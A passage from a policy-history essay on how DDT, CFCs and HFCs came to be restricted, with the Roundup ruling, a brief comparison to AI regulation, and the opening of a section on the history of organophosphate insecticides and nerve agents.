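DDT's long life also made it dangerous. It dissolves in fat far better than in water, so animals store much of what they swallow, and predators take in what their prey have stored. At Clear Lake in California, officials killed gnats with DDD, a close chemical relative, at concentrations of no more than about 0.02 parts per million in the water. Biologists later found 1,600 parts per million, 80,000 times as much, in the fat of grebes, which eat the lake's fish. DDT also breaks down into DDE, which makes some birds lay eggs with shells so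 thin that they crack under the parent.

### The early warnings

In 1945 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that dogs fed DDT stored it in their fat and passed it on in their milk. The next year Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, described how spraying killed fish and birds. They advised people to weigh the value of controlling a pest against the harm to other animals before using DDT, which is close to the test that American law later adopted. Rachel Carson, then a writer at the service, had offered *Reader's Digest* an article about the agency's DDT tests in July 1945, but the magazine turned it down.

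These scientists had shown that DDT built up in animals and killed wildlife, but they had not shown that it made people ill. Its benefits were obvious, and the federal government used DDT itself. According to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), the Department of Agriculture applied about 9.5 million pounds of DDT in its joint programmes with the states between 1945 and 1958. In 1957, it sprayed 4.9 million acres.

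Carson's book *Silent Spring* made DDT a public controversy in 1962. She did not ask for an end to all insecticides, but warned that careless spraying would breed resistant insects and so undermine disease control. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing out DDT. The Forest Service had stopped spraying it near water on its own land in 1957, but the first national limits on other users began in November 1967, when the Department of Agriculture started cancelling particular uses. The warning lag, from 1945 to this first binding limit, was 22 years.

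By then, American farmers and other users had already cut their use of DDT from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s. The EPA attributes the decline to resistant insects, better alternatives and public concern, as well as government restrictions. The group with a stake in keeping DDT was therefore shrinking well before the final decision.

### How benefits entered the law

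The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required companies to register pesticides with the Secretary of Agriculture. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a decision about a newer weedkiller, calls the Secretary's role "relatively passive" because the Secretary could not refuse a registration. Until Congress changed the law in 1964, a company could register a product "under protest" even if officials objected.

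The statute nonetheless treated a pesticide as misbranded, and therefore open to cancellation, if people could not use it without injuring humans, other vertebrates, or useful plants and insects. Hardly any insecticide could pass that test, so courts and officials read the statute as requiring them to balance a pesticide's risks against its benefits, although its text did not mention benefits.

Congress wrote the balancing into law in October 1972. Since then the EPA, which took over pesticide regulation in December 1970, has had to find that a pesticide will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" before registering it. The statute defines an unreasonable risk by "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of the pesticide's use. The maker has to supply the safety data, so it bears the burden of proof, but it can meet that burden partly by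 showing that the product is useful. A pesticide that does some harm can stay on sale if farmers would lose enough without it.

Good intentions do not count in this test, so higher crop yields carry the same weight for a cynical manufacturer as for a sincere one. But a product's stated purpose determines whether the test applies, because the law defines a pesticide as a substance "intended for" destroying or repelling pests. A factory that released the same chemical as waste would face different rules, and the chemical's value in killing weevils would not count in the factory's favour.

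### The hearings of 1971–72

The final decision on DDT came through litigation. The Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers, sued the government for failing to act, and in January 1971 a federal appeals court held that officials had to begin cancellation proceedings whenever a pesticide raised a substantial question of safety. The EPA then issued notices cancelling every remaining use. It declined to suspend sales in the meantime, and declined again when the court told it to reconsider (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

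Thirty-one companies that mixed and sold DDT products demanded a hearing. It ran from August 1971 to March 1972 and produced 9,312 pages of testimony, with 125 expert witnesses. The Department of Agriculture, which had kept the register and sprayed DDT, took the companies' side, but it no longer made the decision.

Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner, recommended in April 1972 that all "essential" uses continue. He accepted that DDT moved up the food chain and could harm beneficial animals. But he concluded that it did not cause cancer or birth defects and that the uses still in dispute did not harm wildlife. He called the evidence from animals that DDT endangered people "skimpy".

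William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled Sweeney on 14 June. In the published opinion (EPA, 1972), he found that DDT could not be controlled once released. It persisted in soil for years and turned up in whales far from any sprayed field. Laboratory feeding studies and comparisons with old museum eggs showed that DDE thinned eggshells. Defenders of DDT have complained ever since that Ruckelshaus reversed the man who heard the witnesses. Ruckelshaus answered that Sweeney had not based any finding on which witnesses seemed more believable.

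The evidence on cancer was weaker. Mice given high doses had developed tumours, but the companies pointed to studies of workers and volunteers who had taken in large amounts without apparent harm. Ruckelshaus replied that those studies were not designed to detect a disease that takes decades to appear, and that there was no unexposed population for comparison because nearly everyone had taken in some DDT. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's physiologist, would have treated this lack of proof as a reason to keep selling. Ruckelshaus wrote that the possibility of cancer was "not a siren to panic" but required someone to identify a public benefit before the use continued. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans.

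He also divided the burden of proof. The EPA had to present evidence of the risk and, if it relied on a substitute, evidence that the substitute existed. The makers then had to persuade him that the risk was small or the substitute inadequate. The outcome for each use therefore depended heavily on what alternatives were available.

| Use of DDT | Substitute in 1972 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton, about 86 percent of domestic use | Yes, mainly methyl parathion | Ended 31 December 1972 |
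| Most vegetables, and peanuts | Yes | Ended 31 December 1972 |
| Military mothproofing and control of bats and mice | Yes | Ended 31 December 1972 |
| Onions, stored sweet potatoes, and green peppers on the Delmarva Peninsula | None clearly established | Growers could ask for a delay and submit more evidence |
| Disease control and quarantine by public officials | Yes, in most cases | Allowed |
| Prescription treatment for body lice | Yes, but itself under review | Allowed |
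| Export | Not considered | Outside the statute |

The table comes close to separating the effect of purpose from that of the factors that usually accompany it, because the chemical and its makers were the same in every row. Protecting cotton and protecting stored sweet potatoes are equally respectable aims, but Ruckelshaus treated them differently because cotton growers had something else to spray. Farmers in Arkansas and Texas were already growing cotton with less DDT, and growers nationally treated only 38 percent of cotton acreage with it.

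Disease control is the exception. Ruckelshaus acknowledged that health officials mostly had alternatives and no longer treated DDT as their first choice, yet he let them keep it, comparing them to physicians who need a full range of drugs. The small quantities and professional supervision must have made this decision easier. Even so, a lack of substitutes cannot fully explain the leniency, some of which seems to have come from the high value people place on disease control. That leniency applied to this use of DDT and did not extend to its use on cotton.

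Methyl parathion, the main substitute for DDT on cotton, was more dangerous to the people spraying it. It is an organophosphate, a type of insecticide that breaks down faster than DDT but is much more poisonous when sprayed. Four people had died when tobacco growers began using it. Ruckelshaus delayed the DDT ban by six months so that officials could train farm workers.

In April 1973 the EPA cancelled the last farm registrations for DDT and refused a new one for stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). In December of that year a federal appeals court upheld the 1972 order. The agency still allowed emergency spraying against a pea weevil in Washington and Idaho and a moth that was defoliating forests in the Northwest, because it had found no effective alternative for either.

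The EPA refused Louisiana's request for 2.25 million pounds of DDT to use on cotton in 1975. Growers had predicted serious damage without DDT. Cotton yields did fall in 1973 and 1974, but a seven-member panel concluded that it could not tell how much of the decline, if any, was due to the loss of DDT (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

### Did restricting DDT cost lives?

Critics have blamed Carson and the American ban for an enormous number of malaria deaths. The novelist Michael Crichton said in a 2003 speech that the ban had killed tens of millions of poor people, mostly children. If that were true, the DDT case would be a warning against restraining useful technologies too readily.

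The dates do not fit the accusation well. In 1969, three years before the American order, the World Health Organization gave up its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide. That campaign had largely left out tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. The order also did not restrict exports. The United States exported about 35 million pounds of DDT in 1972, roughly three times its domestic use, and the last American manufacturer kept producing it for export until 1982.

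Sri Lanka stopped routine DDT spraying in 1964 because malaria had almost disappeared and the government wanted to save money. More than half a million people caught the disease in 1968 and early 1969. The country resumed spraying, but mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and it eventually switched to another insecticide. India never stopped spraying DDT, but its recorded malaria cases rose from about 100,000 in 1965 to more than 6 million in 1976. Resistance was one cause, along with shortages of money and insecticide. Farmers contributed to the resistance by spraying DDT on crops where mosquitoes bred, so limits on farm use may have kept DDT effective against malaria for longer.

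The critics have a better case about the 1990s. South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroid insecticides in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids returned, and malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government resumed using DDT that year and soon introduced a better malaria drug, and by 2002 cases had fallen by about three-quarters. Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to DDT, but some people clearly died because the country had stopped using it. Foreign donors were also reluctant for years to pay for DDT spraying, which pressured poor countries to avoid it even though no statute required them to.

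During that epidemic, diplomats were negotiating a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. The conservation group WWF wanted to end all use of DDT by 2007, and hundreds of malaria specialists signed a letter opposing a deadline. The specialists largely won. The Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001 and which took effect in 2004, bans DDT in farming but lets countries make and use it against disease-carrying insects if they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. These countries must notify the treaty's secretariat and follow World Health Organization guidance. The exemption has no end date, but member countries review the need for it at least every three years.

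This rule is based on purpose, since a health worker may spray a bedroom wall with DDT that a farmer may not put on cotton. It also depends on someone preventing the DDT from being diverted to farms. Worldwide use of DDT for disease control fell from over 5,000 tonnes in 2001 to under 4,000 in 2014. India used most of it and by 2014 was the only known producer, but has since planned to phase it out. Southern African countries have also continued to spray. Most of the recent progress against malaria has come from other methods. One widely used estimate is that malaria control prevented 663 million cases in Africa between 2000 and 2015, and that bed nets treated with pyrethroids prevented 68 percent of them.

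Crichton's figure therefore has little support, although some governments and donors abandoned DDT before they had a reliable replacement. The 1972 order and the treaty avoided that mistake by exempting disease control from the ban.

### Pesticide law as a model for artificial intelligence

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of California's governor, before the state passed its AI law. The report briefly cites American pesticide law as an example of regulation that protects the public while letting an industry prosper. Regulators require toxicity studies and re-examine products as the science changes. Conditional registrations and emergency exemptions prevent sudden damage to harvests. California also helps growers adopt safer methods and fines those who break the rules, and its farms still took in $59.4 billion in 2023.

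Parts of the DDT story support them. The EPA ended a major use without any measurable collapse in cotton, made exceptions for real emergencies and turned down a weak request. But the law they describe has largely existed since 1972, and their short account of it does not mention DDT. Officials took 27 years to end DDT's use on crops, and did so only after an outside group had repeatedly sued the government.

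Bommasani and colleagues conclude from pesticides, building codes and seat belts that a technology can thrive under regulation that, among other things, does not impair its use for its "stated beneficial purpose". Seat belts easily meet that condition, since a car with belts still drives, but DDT does not. Its benefit and its harm came from the same property, and the 1972 order worked by stopping farmers from using it for its stated purpose. They also caution that pesticides are easier to govern than AI because they can be geographically bounded. DDT reached the open ocean, though the point may hold for many other pesticides.

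A recent dispute over the weedkiller Roundup also tests the model. John Durnell, a Missouri man, used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the manufacturer, Monsanto, had not put a cancer warning on the label. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. But in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", the same category as DDT. Some of the disagreement arises because the agency rates the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, not the risk at ordinary doses.

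On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict, seven to two. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, so a jury could not punish the company for omitting a warning the EPA had not required. The company had to report any new evidence, and anyone could petition the agency to act.

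Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, argued that the EPA's approval was never meant to be conclusive. The statute says that registration is no defence to an offence under it, and Missouri was only enforcing a duty to warn that federal law already imposed. She also noted that the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times, and that one of those manufacturers belonged to Bayer, Monsanto's owner.

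The majority treated the clause saying that registration is no defence as a leftover from 1947, when the government had to register whatever companies submitted, so registration proved nothing about safety. Because the EPA now examines each product, its approval counts for more and also protects the maker from lawsuits. The stronger regulator that Congress created in 1972 has therefore made the industry harder to sue. The statute requires only those warnings needed to prevent unreasonable risk, which it defines by weighing costs and benefits, so a product's usefulness can count against requiring a warning.

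How much this matters depends on whether the EPA is right. If glyphosate does not cause cancer at the doses people encounter, juries were punishing a company for an accurate label, and a single national standard strikes the balance that Bommasani and colleagues admire. If the agency is wrong, users have lost one of the few ways to challenge it from outside. In 2022, a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. In the same report that praises pesticide regulation, Bommasani and colleagues credit lawsuits with exposing what tobacco companies knew.

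Lawsuits had put more pressure on Bayer than the EPA had. They had cost Bayer more than $10 billion by the time of the ruling, and its shares rose nearly 19 percent that day, as Feeley and Wind (2026) report in *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'*. The company had already removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households, and said it did so to limit lawsuits, not for safety reasons. In November a court approved a settlement with thousands of cancer patients that could cost Bayer up to $7.25 billion over 20 years, according to the Associated Press' *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (2026).

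The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a state may still ban a pesticide, even though it cannot require a cancer warning on the label. A legislature that has doubts about glyphosate must therefore either accept the EPA's label or ban a product that farmers rely on. A ban will usually meet far more opposition than a warning would have.

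## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. For half a century, people used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel deodorant from spray cans, expand plastic foam and clean circuit boards. Chemists at General Motors had set out to develop a refrigerant that would not poison or burn people, and they succeeded. In June 1974, two scientists warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans about four years later, and by 2010 a treaty had ended nearly all legal uses that release CFCs into the air. The developers' good aim did little to protect CFCs from these restrictions, which counts against the view that such aims make a technology slow to restrain.

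### A refrigerant that was safe to breathe

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on toxic gases: ammonia, sulphur dioxide, or methyl chloride, which is also flammable. A leak at night could kill people in their beds, as happened in Chicago in 1929. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 it asked Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded gasoline, to find something better. Midgley's team chose the gas now known as CFC-12. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it. Unlike his demonstration with tetraethyl lead, this one fairly showed the gas's low toxicity and that it did not burn. GM and DuPont formed a joint company to sell the gas as Freon.

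CFCs are safe indoors because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Rain does not wash them out, and they do not react with the chemicals that clear most pollutants from the air. They last for decades, some for about a century, and slowly mix upward into the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

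Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound, so even a trace of CFCs matters. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer, and a thinner layer lets more of it reach the ground.

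### The 1974 prediction and the spray can

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, in the air all over the Atlantic. The amounts suggested that most of the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, reported in *Nature* that CFCs would survive for 40 to 150 years, break up in the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They had worked this out from laboratory chemistry and calculation, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

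DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, attacked the theory that they deplete ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study, quotes the company dismissing the theory as "a science fiction tale". But DuPont promised Congress, and later newspaper readers, that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. This left critics with the burden of proof, and Robert Kehoe had placed the same burden on critics of lead.

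Unlike Kehoe, DuPont did not control the research. According to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998), the company had paid for work on ozone since 1972 and helped set up an industry research panel. But universities and government agencies had their own money and instruments. By 1976 they had used balloons to show that CFCs thinned out with height, as the theory predicted, and to detect chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

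Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the CFCs in them were easy to replace. Manufacturers could switch to butane and propane, which were cheaper but flammable. Shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant, and many did before any law required it. In 1975 the wax and polish maker S. C. Johnson voluntarily stopped using CFCs.

In 1977 Congress told the EPA to regulate substances whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke gives Radford Byerly, who worked for the House Science Committee, much of the credit for the legislation's wording. The agency did not have to wait for ozone to disappear before acting, a low threshold much like the one the appeals court had accepted for lead a year earlier.

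The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration issued the spray-can ban in March 1978, under older statutes, and it took effect by the end of the year. Scientists had shown by then that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, but they had not detected any loss of ozone, so the agencies banned a popular product because of a prediction. They chose the use of CFCs that people would miss least, and did not restrict refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or solvents.

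### The stall of the early 1980s

In October 1980 the EPA proposed to cap all CFC production. DuPont started an industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. According to Greenpeace, the lobby found a natural ally in the Reagan administration. The EPA shelved the proposal, and DuPont suspended its research on substitutes because it no longer expected regulation. World production, which had been falling since 1974, rose again as the other uses grew.

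Officials had a respectable scientific reason to wait. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer. As laboratories remeasured the reactions involved, its estimate rose to 16.5 percent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. DuPont had correctly pointed out in 1979 that nobody had detected ozone depletion. To an official who read only the latest report in 1984, the problem would have seemed to be going away.

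The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA that year for failing to act. The settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate, so American companies knew that limits might come even without a treaty.

### Antarctica and Montreal

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984, a decline unlike anything models had predicted. One hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level.

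The models had not included clouds. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses air over Antarctica cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, explains that chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that allow ozone destruction. In effect, the cloud surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into ones that spring sunlight can split. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce there, so chlorine monoxide molecules mostly react with each other, which also frees the chlorine.

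Scientists had not established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Some still suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft flying from Chile that month found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell, but the results came out about two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on the global models and had not discussed the hole.

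In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) nonetheless count the ozone hole's political impact among the forces that shaped the treaty. Benedick's account does not rule this out, because delegates could have set aside an unexplained finding while voters at home worried about it.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. It capped CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 percent of that level from 1993, and at 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten extra years to comply. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that had not joined. They agreed to review the science at least every four years, and could then deepen the cuts by a vote instead of negotiating a new treaty.

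Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions in CFCs. On 15 March a NASA-organized panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the populated northern latitudes since 1969, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

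Governments meeting in London in 1990 replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to January 1996. China and India had refused to join a treaty that would make them pay to fix pollution other countries had caused. The London meeting therefore set up the Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for its first three years, to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* describes how an executive committee manages the fund while United Nations agencies and the World Bank run the projects.

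### What shortened the delay

The warning lag for CFCs starts with the paper of June 1974.

| Limit | Took effect | Full years since the warning | Evidence when governments decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on most CFC spray cans | End of 1978 | 4 | Chlorine in the stratosphere, no measured ozone loss |
| Montreal Protocol freeze | July 1989 | 15 | Severe loss over Antarctica, cause disputed |
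| Phase-out in rich countries | January 1996 | 21 | CFCs shown to cause the Antarctic loss, ozone falling elsewhere |
| Phase-out in developing countries | January 2010 | 35 | The same |

The first lasting national limits took 51 years for leaded gasoline and 22 for DDT. The figures for CFCs leave out the 44 years between Midgley's demonstration and the warning, when nobody suspected any harm. That delay caused a great deal of damage, but it did not come from reluctance to regulate.

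Smith records that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which rules out the popular explanation that DuPont supported the ban because its patent on Freon was running out. Smith also finds that DuPont's management stayed consistent through the first three phases of its strategy, so new managers do not explain the changes either.

DuPont's interest in the market for replacements is a better explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers newer, more profitable markets. Limits on supply would also push up the price of the CFCs still on sale. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes DuPont manager Michael Parr as saying of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Congress took some of that money with a tax on CFCs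 from 1990.

But DuPont could have made the same calculation about profit after Reagan took office in 1981. Instead, it suspended its research into replacements. A refrigerator maker will not pay several times as much for a new coolant while the old one is still on sale, so the replacements had no market until the law restricted CFCs. Once American companies expected limits at home, they had good reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. The profit motive therefore better explains why industry stopped resisting limits than why governments started acting.

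Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations had a pervasive, even hegemonic, influence over ozone policy. The sequence of events suggests that their influence had limits. DuPont lost the spray-can business against its wishes and was still defending CFCs 20 days before it gave them up.

The chemistry of the substitutes also helped. A version of DDT that broke down quickly would have been less useful, but a refrigerant has to be stable only inside the machine. Chemists could add hydrogen, which makes the molecule break down in the lower atmosphere, and leave out the chlorine. The resulting hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, do not destroy ozone. When the treaty was signed in 1987, no factory was producing the main one, HFC-134a, on a commercial scale. But the companies knew roughly what they would be making, and DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years. CFC solvents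 turned out to be easier to replace than expected. In January 1988 AT&T announced that a cleaner made from orange peel could replace CFCs on much of its electronics.

Few people had a stake in CFCs themselves. Only five American companies made them, and CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Hundreds of millions of people relied on refrigerators, but they didn't care which gas was inside as long as their food stayed cold.

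The harm was easy to understand. Newspapers reported in 1987 that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, preferred hats and sunscreen to a treaty, and the ridicule that followed hurt the treaty's opponents. The EPA's cost-benefit analysis also favoured a treaty. The agency estimated that complying with the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. These estimates ran far into the future and depended on the value the agency put on a life. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The agency also thought the United States would gain more than it lost by cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

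Treaty design mattered more after 1987, because the trade ban made it expensive to stay out of the treaty and the fund helped countries pay the costs of joining. Neither explains the 1978 ban, which happened because spray cans had cheap substitutes and the agencies were willing to act on a prediction.

The good purpose of CFCs had little visible effect on whether they were regulated. American officials restricted them before anyone had measured harm. The usefulness of each product did affect the order of the restrictions, since officials banned CFCs in spray cans 17 years before they banned them in new refrigerators. Refrigerators were also harder to convert, so the order may have depended on the availability of substitutes as much as on the value of refrigeration.

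### Inhalers

Medical uses show more clearly that officials protect some purposes more than others. Until the 1990s, pressurized asthma inhalers used CFCs as the propellant. The 1978 ban exempted these inhalers and a few other products, such as contraceptive foams. In 1992 the members of the Protocol adopted a general test for exemptions. A use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no acceptable alternative. Governments then applied for a fixed quantity of CFCs each year.

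The first American inhaler with an HFC propellant went on sale in 1996, but the United States allowed CFC versions of the most common asthma drug, albuterol, until the end of 2008, and the last CFC inhalers until 2013. Regulators wanted enough alternatives on the market that no patient would go without. Price was a problem because the old inhalers had cheap generic versions and the new ones were under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the out-of-pocket cost of an albuterol prescription for privately insured Americans rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 in 2008.

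The 12-year delay, longer than a deodorant company could have expected, resembles the exemption for disease control in the DDT order. In both cases, officials tolerated a harmful substance after alternatives had appeared because the use was medical and the amounts were small.

### The replacement that warmed the planet

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. CFC-12 is several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate. But by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older gases and more people were buying cooling appliances. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the treaty's United Nations office, cites a projection that without controls, annual HFC emissions would have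 nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

In October 2016, after seven years of talks, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to amend the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs. The amendment extended the treaty beyond its original purpose, because HFCs do not damage ozone. Rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 percent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The cuts are expected to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

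DuPont again supported phasing out its own product, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Inhalers are again among the hardest products to change because any new propellant has to meet strict safety standards. Some aircraft fire-suppression systems also have no fully satisfactory alternative.

This time, governments acted against the harm within about 25 years of HFCs entering mass production. They could use the treaty, the fund and the list of companies involved that they already had.

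### Cheating, leaks and recovery

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government increased inspections and prosecuted offenders, and emissions had returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

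The modelling study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production would have delayed the hole's disappearance by a few years. The outcome was therefore good, but partly by luck, because the samplers happened to be downwind. Nobody has fully accounted for the rest of the increase, and large parts of the world still have no suitable monitoring station. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members discussed adding stations, chiefly in the global South, at their meeting in November 2026, but could not agree on how to run them. They also noted an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas.

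Overall compliance is nevertheless high. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and since about 2000 the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The United Nations assesses the ozone layer every four years, and the full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA and NASA scientists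 calculate that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

A 2006 report forecast that chlorine would fall back to its 1980 level in 2049, but by 2022 the forecast had moved to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the later date to changed modelling assumptions, unexpected emissions, and larger releases than expected from lawfully made chemicals, including those in old equipment.

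Some of these releases come from an exemption based on purpose. The Protocol does not limit CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for making something else. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that feedstock use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6 percent and reports that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, the paper projects that chlorine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. This seven-year delay is longer than the few years expected from a decade of illegal CFC-11 production. The largest contributor is carbon tetrachloride, and demand for it is growing mainly because manufacturers use it to make the refrigerants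 that are replacing HFCs.

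## Insecticides and nerve agents: similar chemicals made for opposite purposes

Organophosphates are a family of phosphorus compounds that includes many common insecticides as well as sarin, VX and other nerve agents. They poison by disabling an enzyme that normally ends nerve signals, so muscles and glands keep receiving signals until the victim can no longer breathe. Farmers can buy some organophosphates in a farm shop, while almost every government has promised never to make others as weapons. Comparing the two groups comes closer than any of the earlier cases to separating a technology's purpose from its chemistry, but the comparison is imperfect because nerve agents are much more toxic than the insecticides now on sale.

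### How insecticide research produced weapons

In the 1930s Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides. He hoped to help fight world hunger, according to the Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. On 23 December 1936 he made tabun, which killed insects very well. A few weeks later a small spill left him and an assistant short of breath with pinpoint pupils, which showed that tabun was too dangerous for farmers to spray. A 1935 decree required German firms to report inventions with possible military uses, so the company told the army, which made the work secret.

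Schrader discovered sarin in 1938 and called its toxicity "astonishingly high". Army laboratories in Berlin found it ten times as toxic as tabun (Oxford University Press, 2009). Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War but never used it in battle, partly because Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too.

Schrader kept working on insecticides and developed parathion in 1944. Farmers in many countries used it after the war, and it poisoned many of the people who sprayed it. Methyl parathion, a close relative, later replaced DDT on American cotton.

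British chemists had an experience similar to Schrader's in the 1950s. The chemical company ICI began selling the insecticide amiton in 1954, but soon withdrew it because it was too dangerous to people. ICI had told the government's chemical weapons laboratory at Porton Down about the compound. British officials shared the research with the United States, and further work on related compounds led to VX, which the American army began producing in 1961.

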